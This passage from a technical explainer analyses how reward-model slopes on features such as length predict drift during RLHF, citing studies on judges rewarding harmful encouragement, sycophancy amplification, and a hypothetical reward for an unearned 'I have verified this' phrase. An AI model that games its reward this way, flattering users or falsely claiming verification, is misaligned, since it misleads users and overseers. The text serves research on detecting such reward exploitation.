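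Not all of the variation between prompts comes from the free constant. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with the same fixed instruction and scored the responses again. The scores still clustered substantially by original prompt for every model, even though the models were no longer given that prompt. Responses to one prompt presumably share a topic, a vocabulary and a format, and these affect the reward. The within-prompt slope removes the influence of anything that all responses to a prompt share, but not the influence of features that vary among them, such as the amount of detail.

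### Does adding more features to the regression help?

The obvious response to an omitted feature is to include it. Buja and colleagues describe what a regression with several features then computes. To get the coefficient on length, one first regresses length on all the other features and keeps the residual, L•, which is the part of length that the other features do not predict linearly. The coefficient is

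Cov(L•, r) / Var(L•).

In the example with length and detail, a regression on both features gives 0.2 for length and 1.0 for detail in all three samples. If reward is linear and the auditor has measured every feature that matters, the coefficients do not depend on the sampling distribution. Similarly, adding an indicator variable for each prompt gives the within-prompt slope.

Adjusting for other features is less reliable when the features are highly correlated. If length and detail have a correlation of 0.95, only about 10 per cent of the variance in length remains after adjusting for detail, and the standard error of the length coefficient is about 3.2 times as large as it would be with uncorrelated features and the same noise. More data reduces this error, but not the influence of anything still missing from the regression. A small remaining variance, Var(L•), magnifies that influence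 because Var(L•) is the denominator of the omitted-feature term.

Unmeasured features remain a problem, and adding only some of them can make the estimate worse. Suppose that reward = 0.2·L + 1.0·G + 1.0·H, where H is a score for the absence of repetition. With each extra 100 tokens, detail (G) rises by 0.5 and H falls by 0.4, and the two are otherwise unrelated.

| Features in the regression | Coefficient on length |
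|---|---|
| Length | 0.3 |
| Length and detail | −0.2 |
| Length, detail and absence of repetition | 0.2 |

The slope changes sign with each added feature. Controlling for detail but not for repetition gives an estimate further from the true weight of 0.2 than controlling for nothing. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* raises the same concern about studies that add explanatory variables one at a time, since more information could lead to a series of inconsistent conclusions. A coefficient that has stayed stable through several additions is somewhat reassuring, but the next feature could still change it.

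The regression needs a separate product term for each interaction between features. Ten features have 45 pairs, so a regression that includes all of them needs many more responses. If reward is curved in some of the features, the coefficients also depend on the joint distribution of all the features.

Each added control also changes what the length coefficient measures. In the first sample, the slope of 0.7 measures how much higher longer responses score, including the effect of the extra detail they contain. The coefficient of 0.2 measures the reward for length with detail held constant. An auditor who wants to know whether this policy's longer outputs score higher needs the 0.7, but the 0.2 is more useful for checking a suspicion that the reward model favors padding. If the regression also includes headings, lists, examples and code blocks, the length coefficient measures the reward for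 length with those held constant too. Two audits with different controls can therefore both be correct even if their length coefficients differ.

Analysts often describe such a coefficient as the effect of one feature "at constant levels" of the others. Buja and colleagues warn that this description fails if the true relation isn't linear, because the calculation compares linearly adjusted values rather than responses that match on every other feature. Rewriting a response so that only its length changes would come closer to that description.

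### A regression across eleven policies and three environments

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) fitted regressions with several features to responses from reinforcement learning. They trained 11 language models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three simulated environments. In Therapy Talk, users of a therapy chatbot discuss problems such as drinking. In Action Advice, users ask a general assistant whether they should start doing something harmful. In Political QA, users ask the assistant for its views on political questions. The training was on-policy, meaning each model learned only from its own sampled responses.

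The reward came from another language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompted to predict how a particular user would rate the response from 1 to 10. It was a prompted judge rather than a reward model trained on comparisons, but both give each response a single score. Half of the users were "gameable", meaning they wanted encouragement for a harmful plan or agreement with their politics. Larger models exploited these users less in Therapy Talk but more in the other two environments.

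To find out what the judge had rewarded, the researchers took 15,636 responses to gameable users, about 5,000 from each environment. They regressed reward on a harmfulness score from a second language model and on nine text features, including response length. They fitted a separate regression for each environment, with reward and features measured in standard deviations. They computed confidence intervals by resampling whole policies, because responses from one policy tend to resemble each other.

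| | Action Advice | Therapy Talk | Political QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward variance explained by harmfulness score alone | 29% | 5% | 65% |
| Reward variance explained with text features added | 48% | 24% | 70% |
| Caution phrases ("before making") | lower reward | lower reward | lower reward |
| Referral to a professional | lowers reward | lowers reward | raises it slightly |
| Questions to the user | raise reward | raise reward | no effect |
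| Contrastive words ("however") | lower reward | lower reward | raise reward |
| Lists, headings or bold type | lower reward | no clear effect | raise it slightly |

Harmfulness had the largest coefficient in Action Advice and Political QA, but in Therapy Talk caution phrases had a larger one. The Therapy Talk responses were less harmful in general, which may explain the lower coefficient for harmfulness there. Eshuijs and colleagues warn against concluding that the judge penalized harmful encouragement less in Therapy Talk.

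A rough calculation supports the warning. The standard deviation of reward was 0.84 points in Action Advice and 0.91 in Therapy Talk. Given the explained variance, one standard deviation of harmfulness went with about 0.45 points of reward in Action Advice and 0.21 in Therapy Talk. If harmfulness scores varied about twice as widely in Action Advice, the reward per point of harmfulness would be the same in both. A difference in spread is a much less plausible explanation for Political QA, where one standard deviation of harmfulness went with 2.2 points of reward.

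Two of the text results show these difficulties. The number of open questions (those beginning with words such as "what" or "how") had a significant coefficient in Action Advice, and the total number of questions had one in Therapy Talk. The two counts overlap, and the researchers suggest that each regression may have assigned the shared effect to one of them. They also expected contrastive words to lower the reward in Political QA, because these users wanted agreement. But when they read the responses, they found that many mentioned the opposing view first and then used the contrast to explain why the user was right. The coefficient on "however" may therefore come largely from this pattern of argument, which the regression did not include as a feature. If a policy used the word to introduce real objections, the coefficient might well be negative even with the same judge.

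Comparing environments cannot isolate the effect of sampling, because the judge's instructions changed along with the responses. The instructions in Therapy Talk stated that long and repetitive responses are bad, and those in both advice environments stated that the user hates refusals. The Political QA instructions included neither statement and described the user's ideology instead. The harmfulness score was also defined differently in Political QA, where it measured agreement with the user's politics. The instructions to the policies differed too. In both advice environments they prohibited bullets and lists, so a response with a list also ignored an instruction.

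The gain in explained variance is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the text features after looking at the responses whose reward differed most from their harmfulness score. The regressions also pool different prompts, so the coefficients mix within-prompt and between-prompt differences.

A cleaner test would keep the judge, its instructions and the prompts fixed and fit a separate regression for each policy. The 11 policies in a single environment come close to this design, but Eshuijs and colleagues report only the combined coefficients for each environment.

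## What does the slope on supervised fine-tuning outputs predict about training?

Reinforcement learning starts from the SFT model, so the reward model first scores SFT outputs. The length slope measured on these outputs, multiplied by the variance of length, predicts how fast mean length initially changes. This prediction is exact for an idealised, very small update and less reliable for larger or less idealised ones.

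### The covariance law

Take a policy p and choose a new policy that maximises expected reward minus 1/η times the KL divergence from p. The number η is the step size, and a penalty coefficient λ corresponds to η = 1/λ. For each prompt x, the solution is

p_η(y | x) = p(y | x)·exp(η·r(x, y)) / E_p[exp(η·r(x, y))].

If one response scores a point more than another, the step multiplies its relative probability by e^η. The mean of a feature f under the new policy is

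E_η[f] = E_p[f·exp(η·r)] / E_p[exp(η·r)],

and the quotient rule gives

dE_η[f]/dη = E_η[f·r] − E_η[f]·E_η[r] = Cov_η(f, r).

At η = 0 the new policy is still p, so the mean of f starts to change at the rate Cov_p(f, r). The reliance coefficient is this covariance divided by the variance of f, so the initial rate is slope times variance. With many prompts, the calculation applies to each one separately, and the average rate is

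E[Cov(f, r | x)] = β_within·E[Var(f | x)].

The within-prompt slope is therefore the one that matters here.

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) proves this result for training that combines several objectives into one score. The mean of an objective changes by η times its average within-prompt covariance with the score, plus an error of order η². The theorem requires the objective to be bounded and E[exp(η·score)] to be finite for all η near zero. The proof doesn't depend on the objective being a reward, so it applies to any bounded feature. Length is bounded because developers cap it (at 1,024 tokens in Lu and Jiang's experiments).

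Evolutionary biologists know a close relative of this formula as the Price equation, which *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) applies to learning algorithms. It splits the change in a trait's mean into a covariance between the trait and relative fitness, and a term for changes in the trait itself. In the KL-regularised step the second term is zero, since responses become more or less frequent but their text stays the same. (Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a related decomposition for traits of language models.)

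The covariance includes the effect of everything that varies with length. In the earlier example with reward = 0.2·L + 1.0·G, where detail G rises by 0.5 per 100 tokens, the length slope is 0.7. Mean length initially rises at a rate of 0.7·Var(L), not 0.2·Var(L), because the training step reinforces whole responses, and longer ones tend to be more detailed. To predict the initial effect of training on length, an auditor should therefore use the simple slope, without controls for other features.

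### A steep slope needs variance

Suppose half of SFT responses contain a bulleted list and average 0.3 points more reward than those without one. Suppose also that one response in a hundred contains a phrase such as "I have verified this", and that these responses average 3 points more than the rest. For a feature that is either present or absent, the slope is this difference in mean reward, and the feature's variance is q(1 − q), where q is the share of responses that have it.

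| | Bulleted list | Verification phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Slope (points of reward) | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Variance on SFT outputs | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
| Initial rate (slope × variance) | 0.075 | 0.030 |
| Share at η = 0 | 50% | 1% |
| Share at η = 1 | 57% | 17% |
| Share at η = 2 | 65% | 80% |

The verification phrase has ten times the list's slope but at first spreads less than half as fast, and later overtakes the list. The last two rows use a formula from Lu and Jiang's two-response example, in which each unit of η adds the reward gap to the log-odds. These rows are exact if reward depends only on the feature in question.

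An auditor should therefore report the slope and the variance together. Their product predicts which features move first. A rare feature with a steep slope may still move later in training. If no SFT response has the feature, its variance is zero, its slope is undefined, and the idealised step can never introduce it.

The same factor q(1 − q) appears in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), where sycophancy means endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed. When a model almost always corrects the user, q is close to zero, so a reward for agreement has almost no initial effect.

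For a single prompt, the mean of f initially shifts by η·corr(f, r)·SD(r), measured in standard deviations of f. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so no feature's mean can initially shift by more than η·SD(r) of its standard deviations. If the correlation between length and reward is 0.72, the initial shift in mean length is 72 per cent of that maximum.

### The toy example: predicted and exact lengths

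In the toy example, SFT lengths, measured in hundreds of tokens, have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the slope is 0.6. The covariance law predicts a mean length of 2 + 0.6·η.

The exact answer is also available. Treat lengths as exactly normal and suppose that rewards scatter around the curve in the same way at every length, so that the scatter cancels. Multiplying the normal density by exp(η·(L − 0.1·L²)) gives another normal density, with variance 1/(1 + 0.2·η) and mean

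(2 + η) / (1 + 0.2·η).

| η | Predicted mean length | Exact mean length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 230 tokens | 227 tokens |
| 1 | 260 tokens | 250 tokens |
| 2 | 320 tokens | 286 tokens |
| 5 | 500 tokens | 350 tokens |
| 25 | 1,700 tokens | 450 tokens |

The law overstates the increase by a factor of 1 + 0.2·η, so it is 10 per cent too high at η = 0.5 and twice the true value at η = 5. The last row corresponds to λ = 0.04, the penalty that Singhal and colleagues used. The toy reward has an invented scale, so the row is not evidence about their runs, but it shows that an initial rate can be a very poor forecast of the final policy. The exact mean never passes 500 tokens, where the curve peaks.

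The error comes entirely from the curvature of the reward. If reward were 0.6·L and lengths were normal, the mean would be 2 + 0.6·η for every η. With the curved reward, both the slope and the variance fall as responses get longer.

An auditor can use the same SFT sample to estimate when the prediction will start to fail. The next term in the expansion is (η²/2)·Cov(f, (r − r̄)²), where r̄ is the mean reward for the prompt. In the toy example it is −0.12·η². Including it gives 248 tokens at η = 1, close to the exact 250, but 200 tokens at η = 5, as far below the exact 350 as the original prediction is above it. The term is therefore more useful for detecting when the prediction is unreliable than for correcting it. Once it is a sizeable fraction of the first-order term, the initial rate is no longer a good guide.

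Larger steps can even reverse the direction of the change. Shapira and colleagues show that the exact change for any η is Cov_p(f, exp(η·r)) / E_p[exp(η·r)]. The exponential gives the most weight to the highest rewards, so a few high-reward responses can outweigh the rest. For example, suppose that half of all responses have a feature. Those without it always get a reward of 0, while those with it get −0.5 in 95 per cent of cases and 5 in the rest. The mean reward with the feature is −0.225, so the law predicts that the feature will become rarer. It does for small η, but above η ≈ 0.22 it becomes more common than it was at the start, and at η = 0.5 it appears in 57 per cent of responses. An auditor with a small sample might miss the high-reward responses.

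### Length in early RLHF runs

The 2023 experiments by Singhal and colleagues remain a useful test because the team trained policies against several reward models from the same starting points. They used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model in three settings. Human annotators supplied the comparisons for general question answering. The comparisons for technical question answering came from upvotes on Stack Exchange, and those for dialogue came from responses that a language model wrote under instructions to be more or less helpful.

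To estimate how much of the reward gain came from length, they grouped responses by length into 20-token bins and compared the mean reward in each bin before and after PPO. The gain within bins was 2 per cent of the total in general question answering, 27 per cent in dialogue and 53 per cent in technical question answering. The rest came from the shift towards longer responses. In general question answering, few outputs from before PPO were similar in length to those from after it, so they repeated the comparison with three times the KL penalty. The share within bins was still only 15 per cent.

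The share that this method assigns to length also includes any reward for the extra detail in longer responses.

They also trained three variants of the reward model. One used comparisons balanced by length, another added comparisons in which the losing response answered a different prompt, and the third used only comparisons on which an earlier reward model had low confidence. Each cell below gives the average within-prompt correlation between length and reward, followed by mean length after PPO.

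| Reward model | General questions (SFT: 100 tokens) | Technical questions (SFT: 203 tokens) | Dialogue (SFT: 59 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.72, 230 tokens | 0.55, 257 tokens | 0.67, 94 tokens |
| Balanced by length | −0.13, no PPO result | −0.09, 148 tokens | 0.62, 82 tokens |
| Added mismatched pairs | 0.35, 139 tokens | 0.37, 256 tokens | 0.43, 112 tokens |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 0.67, 141 tokens | 0.31, 244 tokens | 0.57, 97 tokens |

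The sign of the correlation matched the direction of the length change in all 11 runs. In ten of them, the correlation was positive and outputs became longer, which would also happen if PPO lengthened responses for some other reason. The remaining run, which used the balanced reward model for technical questions, is the informative one because the correlation was slightly negative and outputs became 55 tokens shorter.

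The correlations predict the size of the change poorly. In dialogue, the reward model with the lowest correlation produced the longest outputs. In the technical setting, a correlation of −0.09 accompanied about as large a change as a correlation of 0.55. This is unsurprising because the law uses a covariance and applies to the start of training, whereas these figures are correlations and final lengths. Technical answers also had little room to grow because they were already close to the maximum length, as Singhal and colleagues point out.

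Another of their experiments used a reward that depended only on length and peaked at a chosen target. Simulated annotators preferred the resulting policy to the SFT model 56, 59 and 64 per cent of the time in the general, technical and dialogue settings, compared with 58, 58 and 63 per cent for PPO with the learned reward models. In general question answering and dialogue, the policy also did better than picking the longest of eight SFT outputs, even though its outputs were shorter, so training on length had evidently changed other properties too. The covariance law predicts such changes, because a reward for length also favours whatever correlates with length in the SFT outputs. However, Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty helped by discouraging repetitive text, since removing it reduced the preference rates to 53 per cent in general question answering and 51 per cent in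 dialogue.

### Newer tests of the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested the predicted direction for sycophancy. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first answer. For each question, they instructed a model to write 64 responses endorsing the user's view and 64 correcting it, then scored the responses with public reward models. The endorsing responses had a higher mean reward than the correcting ones on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts.

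They then split the prompts by the sign of this difference and applied best-of-N selection, which draws N responses from an instruction-tuned model and keeps the one with the highest reward. As N grew, endorsement became more common on prompts with a positive difference and less common on the others. The sign therefore predicted the direction of the change, even though a different model had written the responses used to measure it. Best-of-N selection doesn't change the model's parameters, so the result supports the reasoning about selection but doesn't test what happens when training updates a network's parameters.

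A PPO-trained version of the model endorsed the user's error more often than the SFT version over the full set of prompts. This can happen even if the difference is positive on only a minority of prompts. The law multiplies each prompt's difference by q(1 − q) and averages the results, so a few prompts with large differences and varied responses can outweigh many others.

Lu and Jiang used the covariance to control training. They trained three Qwen models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with separate rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. In one model, fixed equal weights on the rewards quickly reduced accuracy while favouring conciseness and clarity. Their method estimates the covariance between each reward and the weights that the update gives to responses, and increases the weight on a reward when its covariance falls below a target. This balanced the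 three objectives better with both a simple policy-gradient algorithm and a clipped one. The experiments support using covariance as a warning signal, but they don't test whether it predicts the size of each change.

### Clipped updates and shared parameters

PPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) do not calculate the idealised step. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A gradient update then makes responses with positive advantages more likely.

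GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, which changes the quantity that predicts the first push on f. For each prompt, the covariance of f with the advantage becomes corr(f, r)·SD(f), so a prompt whose rewards hardly differ can count as much as one whose rewards differ widely. For GRPO, an auditor should therefore average this product over prompts instead of the covariance of f with the raw reward.

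Clipping limits how much one batch of responses can change the policy. Once a token's probability has moved more than a set proportion (often 20 per cent) in the direction its advantage favours, the token stops contributing to the gradient. Lu and Jiang show that an objective that would improve without clipping still improves with it if the discarded part of the gradient is small enough relative to the expected improvement. Clipping has no effect at the first update on a fresh batch, because no probability has moved yet. It matters more when an algorithm makes many updates on the same batch.

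Shared parameters are a more serious problem. In the idealised step, every response has its own probability, which can change independently apart from the need to sum to one. In a network, an update that makes one response more likely also affects others. For a small step of ordinary gradient ascent on expected reward, the change in the mean of f is proportional to

E[(f(y) − f̄)·(r(y′) − r̄)·K(y, y′)],

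where y and y′ are independent samples and K(y, y′) is the inner product of the gradients of their log-probabilities. K measures how much training on y′ raises the log-probability of y. It also links different prompts, so rewarding long answers to medical questions may lengthen answers to cooking questions, even if the reward model is indifferent to length there.

Lu and Jiang recover the simple covariance law for a policy that has a separate parameter for each possible response and is updated by a natural gradient step, which measures distance by changes in the policy's probabilities and not in its parameters. Real language models meet neither condition. With ordinary gradients, the frequency of a rare feature can initially change even more slowly than the law predicts. If a single parameter sets the log-odds of a feature, the initial rate is proportional to q²(1 − q)² instead of q(1 − q).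 For the same reward gap, a feature found in half of all responses then changes in frequency about 640 times as fast at first as one found in 1 per cent of them, compared with 25 times under the covariance law.

The experiments also suggest that first-order reasoning isn't the whole explanation. Lu and Jiang found that the gradients of their three objectives rarely pointed in opposing directions, even though accuracy fell in some runs. If gradients never conflict, a small enough step along their sum would not reduce any objective. Step size, sampling noise or the optimiser's rescaling of gradients may therefore have contributed to the drops in accuracy.

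### How the loss can change length without a reward for it

When reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its covariance with length is positive exactly when correct answers are longer on average. *Cliff* (2026) derives the same condition for GRPO by summing the advantages of all tokens in a group, and concludes that GRPO amplifies any correlation between correctness and length in the policy's own samples.

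This holds when every token carries the full advantage of its response. The original GRPO loss, however, averages over the tokens in each response, which divides each token's weight by the response's length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that correct answers tend to become shorter, because short ones receive a stronger push per token, and wrong answers tend to become longer, because long ones receive a weaker penalty per token.

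Mean length can rise even when the slope is zero. For example, suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, each with 200 tokens, and the wrong answers are split equally between 100 and 300 tokens. Correct and wrong answers then have the same mean length, so the covariance law predicts no change.

| Answer | Share | Advantage | Weight after dividing by length (× 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 200 tokens | 50% | +1 | +1.00 |
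| Wrong, 100 tokens | 25% | −1 | −2.00 |
| Wrong, 300 tokens | 25% | −1 | −0.67 |

Lu and Jiang's result for separate parameters still holds when any other weight replaces the reward. The covariance of length with the weights in the last column is about +33 tokens, so mean length starts to rise. Short wrong answers become less likely faster than long ones do, although both get the same reward.

Responses need not become longer overall. If correct and wrong answers had the same distribution of lengths, the opposing pressures on length would cancel in this calculation. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise describes the effect on GRPO as modest because positive and negative samples roughly balance. It reports a stronger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that clips whole responses instead of tokens, where positive samples dominate the gradient and responses become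 shorter.

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO, their version that omits the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Responses grew longer under both methods while reward was rising, but after the rise slowed, they kept growing only under GRPO. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers on test problems were also substantially shorter. Since the methods differ in both divisions, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that removing both divisions also makes the gradient estimates noisier.

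Two other studies fit the explanation. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that repeated fine-tuning on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than fine-tuning on correct ones alone. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), wrong answers became longer than correct ones when a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained with GRPO's averaging. Wrong answers may also be longer because harder problems need more work, so this pattern alone doesn't establish the cause.

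These experiments used automatic checks of correctness instead of reward models, but the same flaw affects RLHF software. Liu and colleagues found division by response length in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, including TRL, which Singhal and colleagues used for their PPO runs. If their version of TRL also divided the loss by response length, part of the length change they measured may have come from the loss rather than the reward model. An auditor can check for this by training briefly with a constant divisor, such as the maximum response length, and comparing the first changes in mean length with the covariance measured on SFT outputs.

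## How does the slope move as the policy drifts during reinforcement learning?

An auditor can sample responses from each checkpoint of a training run, score them with the same reward model and refit the line. In the toy example, training makes responses longer and the length slope falls steadily from its SFT value of 0.6, although the reward model never changes.

### The toy example, checkpoint by checkpoint

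If each update maximises reward minus a KL penalty towards the current policy, the exponential weights from successive updates multiply: exp(η₁·r)·exp(η₂·r) = exp((η₁ + η₂)·r). Ten steps with η = 0.1 therefore lead to the same policy as one step with η = 1, and the total η measures how far the policy has moved from the SFT model.

At a total of η, lengths in the toy example have the mean derived earlier, (2 + η)/(1 + 0.2·η). The slope is 1 minus 0.2 times this mean, which simplifies to 0.6/(1 + 0.2·η).

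| η | Mean length | Variance of length (in hundreds of tokens, squared) | Slope per 100 tokens | Slope × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 tokens | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 250 tokens | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.417 |
| 5 | 350 tokens | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.150 |
| 10 | 400 tokens | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.067 |

By the covariance law, the last column is the rate at which mean length is rising at that point. The slope and the variance shrink by the same factor, so at η = 10 the slope is a third of its initial value and the rate, which is the product of the two, is a ninth.

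The total rise in mean length is the sum of these rates along the path:

E_η[L] − E_0[L] = ∫ Cov_t(L, r) dt = 0.6·η/(1 + 0.2·η), with t running from 0 to η.

At η = 10 this comes to 200 tokens. Extending the first rate over the whole path would give 600 tokens and a predicted mean length of 800, far beyond the peak of the curve.

A few checkpoints are enough for a fair estimate. If we average the rates in each pair of neighbouring rows of the table, multiply each average by the distance between the rows, and add the results, we get a total rise of 218 tokens, close to the true 200.

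An auditor can estimate the total η of a real run, even though nobody sets it directly. On the idealised path, the log of the ratio of a response's current probability to its SFT probability equals η·r plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so the slope of this log ratio on reward within a prompt is η. If the points scatter widely around the line, training has changed the policy in ways that the reward alone doesn't explain, for example through shared parameters.

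Developers usually penalise divergence from the SFT model rather than from the current policy. With very small natural-gradient steps, the policy still follows the same path, but it slows down and stops at η = 1/λ. Before that point, mean length rises at (1 − λ·η) times the covariance of length with reward. With λ = 0.1, the toy policy stops at η = 10, where the slope is still 0.2. Longer responses still score higher there, but the KL penalty exactly offsets this advantage, so mean length no longer changes. A positive slope late in training therefore does not imply that the feature will keep growing. To predict further drift, an auditor should use the covariance of length with the penalised reward, r − λ·log(π/π_SFT), where π and π_SFT are the response's probabilities under the current policy and the SFT model.

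The same accounting applies to behavioural traits, since a trait's frequency is the mean of a feature coded 0 or 1. Apollo Research, with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team verified it empirically across several reinforcement-learning pipelines and models. They note that the discussion currently relies mostly on qualitative arguments, and they want to identify the pressures that spread misaligned traits so that developers can intervene on the cause.

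By the covariance law, how much a trait's frequency drifts depends on the covariance averaged over all training prompts. A trait with a modest positive covariance everywhere can therefore gain more than one with a large covariance in a single environment. The effect of a slope that looks harmless in each environment may still add up over a run.

### Reading a falling slope

In the toy example, the slope falls because the policy moves to a flatter part of the curve. In the idealised plateau from earlier, average reward rises by b per token up to 100 tokens and is flat afterwards, and SFT lengths are normal with a mean of 80 tokens and a standard deviation of 30. The slope on SFT outputs is about 0.75·b. As η grows, responses shorter than 100 tokens become rarer, so the slope approaches zero while mean length approaches 118 tokens. An auditor who sampled only the final policy would find no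 length bias in the reward model, even though training against it had lengthened responses by nearly half.

Alternatively, the feature may have stopped varying. One example is the phrase "I have verified this", which appeared in 1 per cent of SFT responses and added 3 points of reward.

| η | Share of responses with the phrase | Slope | Slope × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3.0 | 0.030 |
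| 1 | 17% | 3.0 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 80% | 3.0 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 98.8% | 3.0 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 99.94% | 3.0 | 0.002 |

The true slope doesn't fall in this case, but the covariance rises and then collapses, and so does the correlation if the rest of the reward varies as before. At η = 3 the covariance is almost the same as at the start, when nearly every response lacked the phrase. Only the mean distinguishes a feature the policy has barely begun to exploit from one it has exploited almost completely.

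The slope also becomes hard to estimate. In a sample of 1,000 responses at η = 4, an auditor can expect 0.6 responses without the phrase and has a 55 per cent chance of finding none, which leaves the slope undefined. The problem is milder for length, which never becomes constant. As the standard deviation of length falls from 100 to 58 tokens in the toy example, the standard error of the slope grows by a factor of 1.7, given the same number of responses and the same scatter around the fitted line.

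The slope can also fall because other features no longer vary with length as they did. Suppose again that reward = 0.2·L + 1.0·G + 1.0·H, where G measures relevant detail and H the absence of repetition. If G rises by 0.5 per 100 tokens across SFT outputs and H stays constant, the slope is 0.7. Later in training, most responses may already include all the relevant detail, and the longer ones may differ mainly by repeating themselves. If G no longer varies with length and H falls by 0.4 per 100 tokens, the slope is −0.2.

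If all the features are jointly normal and reward is linear in them, the idealised path shifts their means but not their variances or covariances. The slope then stays constant for the whole run, however long the responses become. A change in the slope is therefore evidence of a nonlinear reward, skewed or bounded features, or effects outside the idealised step.

The slope can also rise. Suppose that rewards in the toy example are normally distributed around the curve with a variance of 0.2·L, so they vary more among longer responses. Training favours high-scoring responses at every length, which raises mean reward at length L by η times the variance there. The increase is therefore largest for long responses. At η = 1 the slope is 0.68, compared with 0.5 when the variance is the same at every length and 0.6 on SFT outputs.

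To find the cause of a change in slope, an auditor can run two checkpoints on the same prompts and compare their mean reward at each response length. If the two curves coincide or differ only by a constant, the policy has moved along a fixed curve. If they have different shapes, something else has changed among responses of equal length. The comparison works only where the lengths overlap. At η = 10 in the toy example, about 95 per cent of responses have between 287 and 513 tokens, a range that contains only about 19 per cent of SFT outputs.

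Pooling several checkpoints in one regression is risky. Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5 at every length. By η = 10, selection has raised the average reward at each length by 2.5 points. A pooled regression on equal numbers of SFT and final outputs gives a slope of 1.21, although the slopes at the two checkpoints are 0.6 and 0.2. The pooled slope is too high because the final responses are longer and also score higher for reasons unrelated to length. Subtracting each checkpoint's mean reward and mean length for every prompt removes the problem.

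For each checkpoint, an auditor should record the feature's mean and standard deviation alongside its slope. When the slope is near zero and the mean has not moved since SFT, the feature probably has little effect on the reward over the range sampled. If the mean has moved far, the policy may already have gained most of the reward available from the feature. A large shift does not prove this, because other parts of training can also move the mean. For example, dividing the loss by response length can lengthen responses even when length is not rewarded.

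### A frozen reward and a refitted one

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, trained the same policy once against a frozen reward and once against a reward that they kept refitting. Their method, PARED, uses demonstrations instead of preference comparisons. The demonstrations here were 4,000 answers that GPT-5.1 wrote to prompts from the HH dataset, half for adults and half for children. For each audience, a classifier learns to distinguish the demonstrations from the policy's own responses using eight features, including length, topic proportions, and another language model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that a response is a demonstration.

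The policy was a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations, the researchers trained it using GRPO with a KL penalty. In the frozen condition, they fitted the classifier only once. In the other condition, they refitted it repeatedly, giving equal total weight to the initial data and to recent policy responses with matching demonstrations.

| | Frozen reward | Refitted reward |
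|---|---|---|
| Mean response length | rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens | stayed near 648 tokens |
| Chance that a demonstration outscores a policy response | fell to 7.6% | about 54% |
| Win rate against the original model | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Win rate with length removed from the features | 83.7% | 84.6% |

The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens, so the policy trained on the frozen reward moved far from the behaviour it was supposed to imitate. By the end, the classifier nearly always rated the policy's responses as more demonstration-like than the demonstrations.

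The win rates come from a language-model judge that saw each pair in both orders. The SFT model won 79.0 per cent of its comparisons before any reinforcement learning, so training on the frozen reward made it considerably worse. Removing length from the features prevented almost all of this damage, which is good evidence that the damage came mainly through length. The judge may have its own preferences about length, and the confidence intervals include evaluation noise but not variation between training runs. A policy that started from the original model instead of the SFT model did not show the same large increase in length.

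Wiliński and colleagues inspected the frozen classifiers and found length coefficients of +2.57 for adults and +3.75 for children, per 2,048 tokens. These are logistic coefficients, which describe the log-odds that a response is a demonstration, rather than reliance coefficients in the sense used so far. The model also includes squares and pairwise products of the features. The squared-length coefficients were +2.75 for adults and +0.88 for children. Together, the linear and squared terms raise the log-odds by about 2.4 for adults and 2.0 for children as length goes from 574 to 1,480 tokens. The products add or subtract an amount that depends on the other features, so no single coefficient gives the effect of length.

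The conversion from log-odds to reward is also nonlinear. If the log-odds rise from 0 to 2.4, the reward rises from −0.69 to −0.09. A further rise of 2.4 adds only 0.08, because the reward is the logarithm of a probability and cannot exceed zero. The slope of a linear fit of this reward on length would therefore change as the classifier assigned higher log-odds to the policy's responses, even if the logistic coefficients stayed constant.

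Refitting also differs from remeasuring the slope, which keeps the reward model fixed and changes only the responses, so the policy still trains against the same reward. Wiliński and colleagues changed the reward itself. The stable length of about 648 tokens resulted from a new training signal, so it does not show how the slope of the original reward changed. Measuring that change would require scoring responses from successive checkpoints of the frozen run with the frozen classifier and regressing the rewards on length at each checkpoint.

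The experiment shows that coefficients fitted on early samples can define a reward that fails on later ones. The classifier learned which differences separated demonstrations from the initial responses. Once the policy had changed, those differences no longer separated demonstrations from its responses, and the policy could score well by exaggerating one of them.

### When reward stops tracking quality

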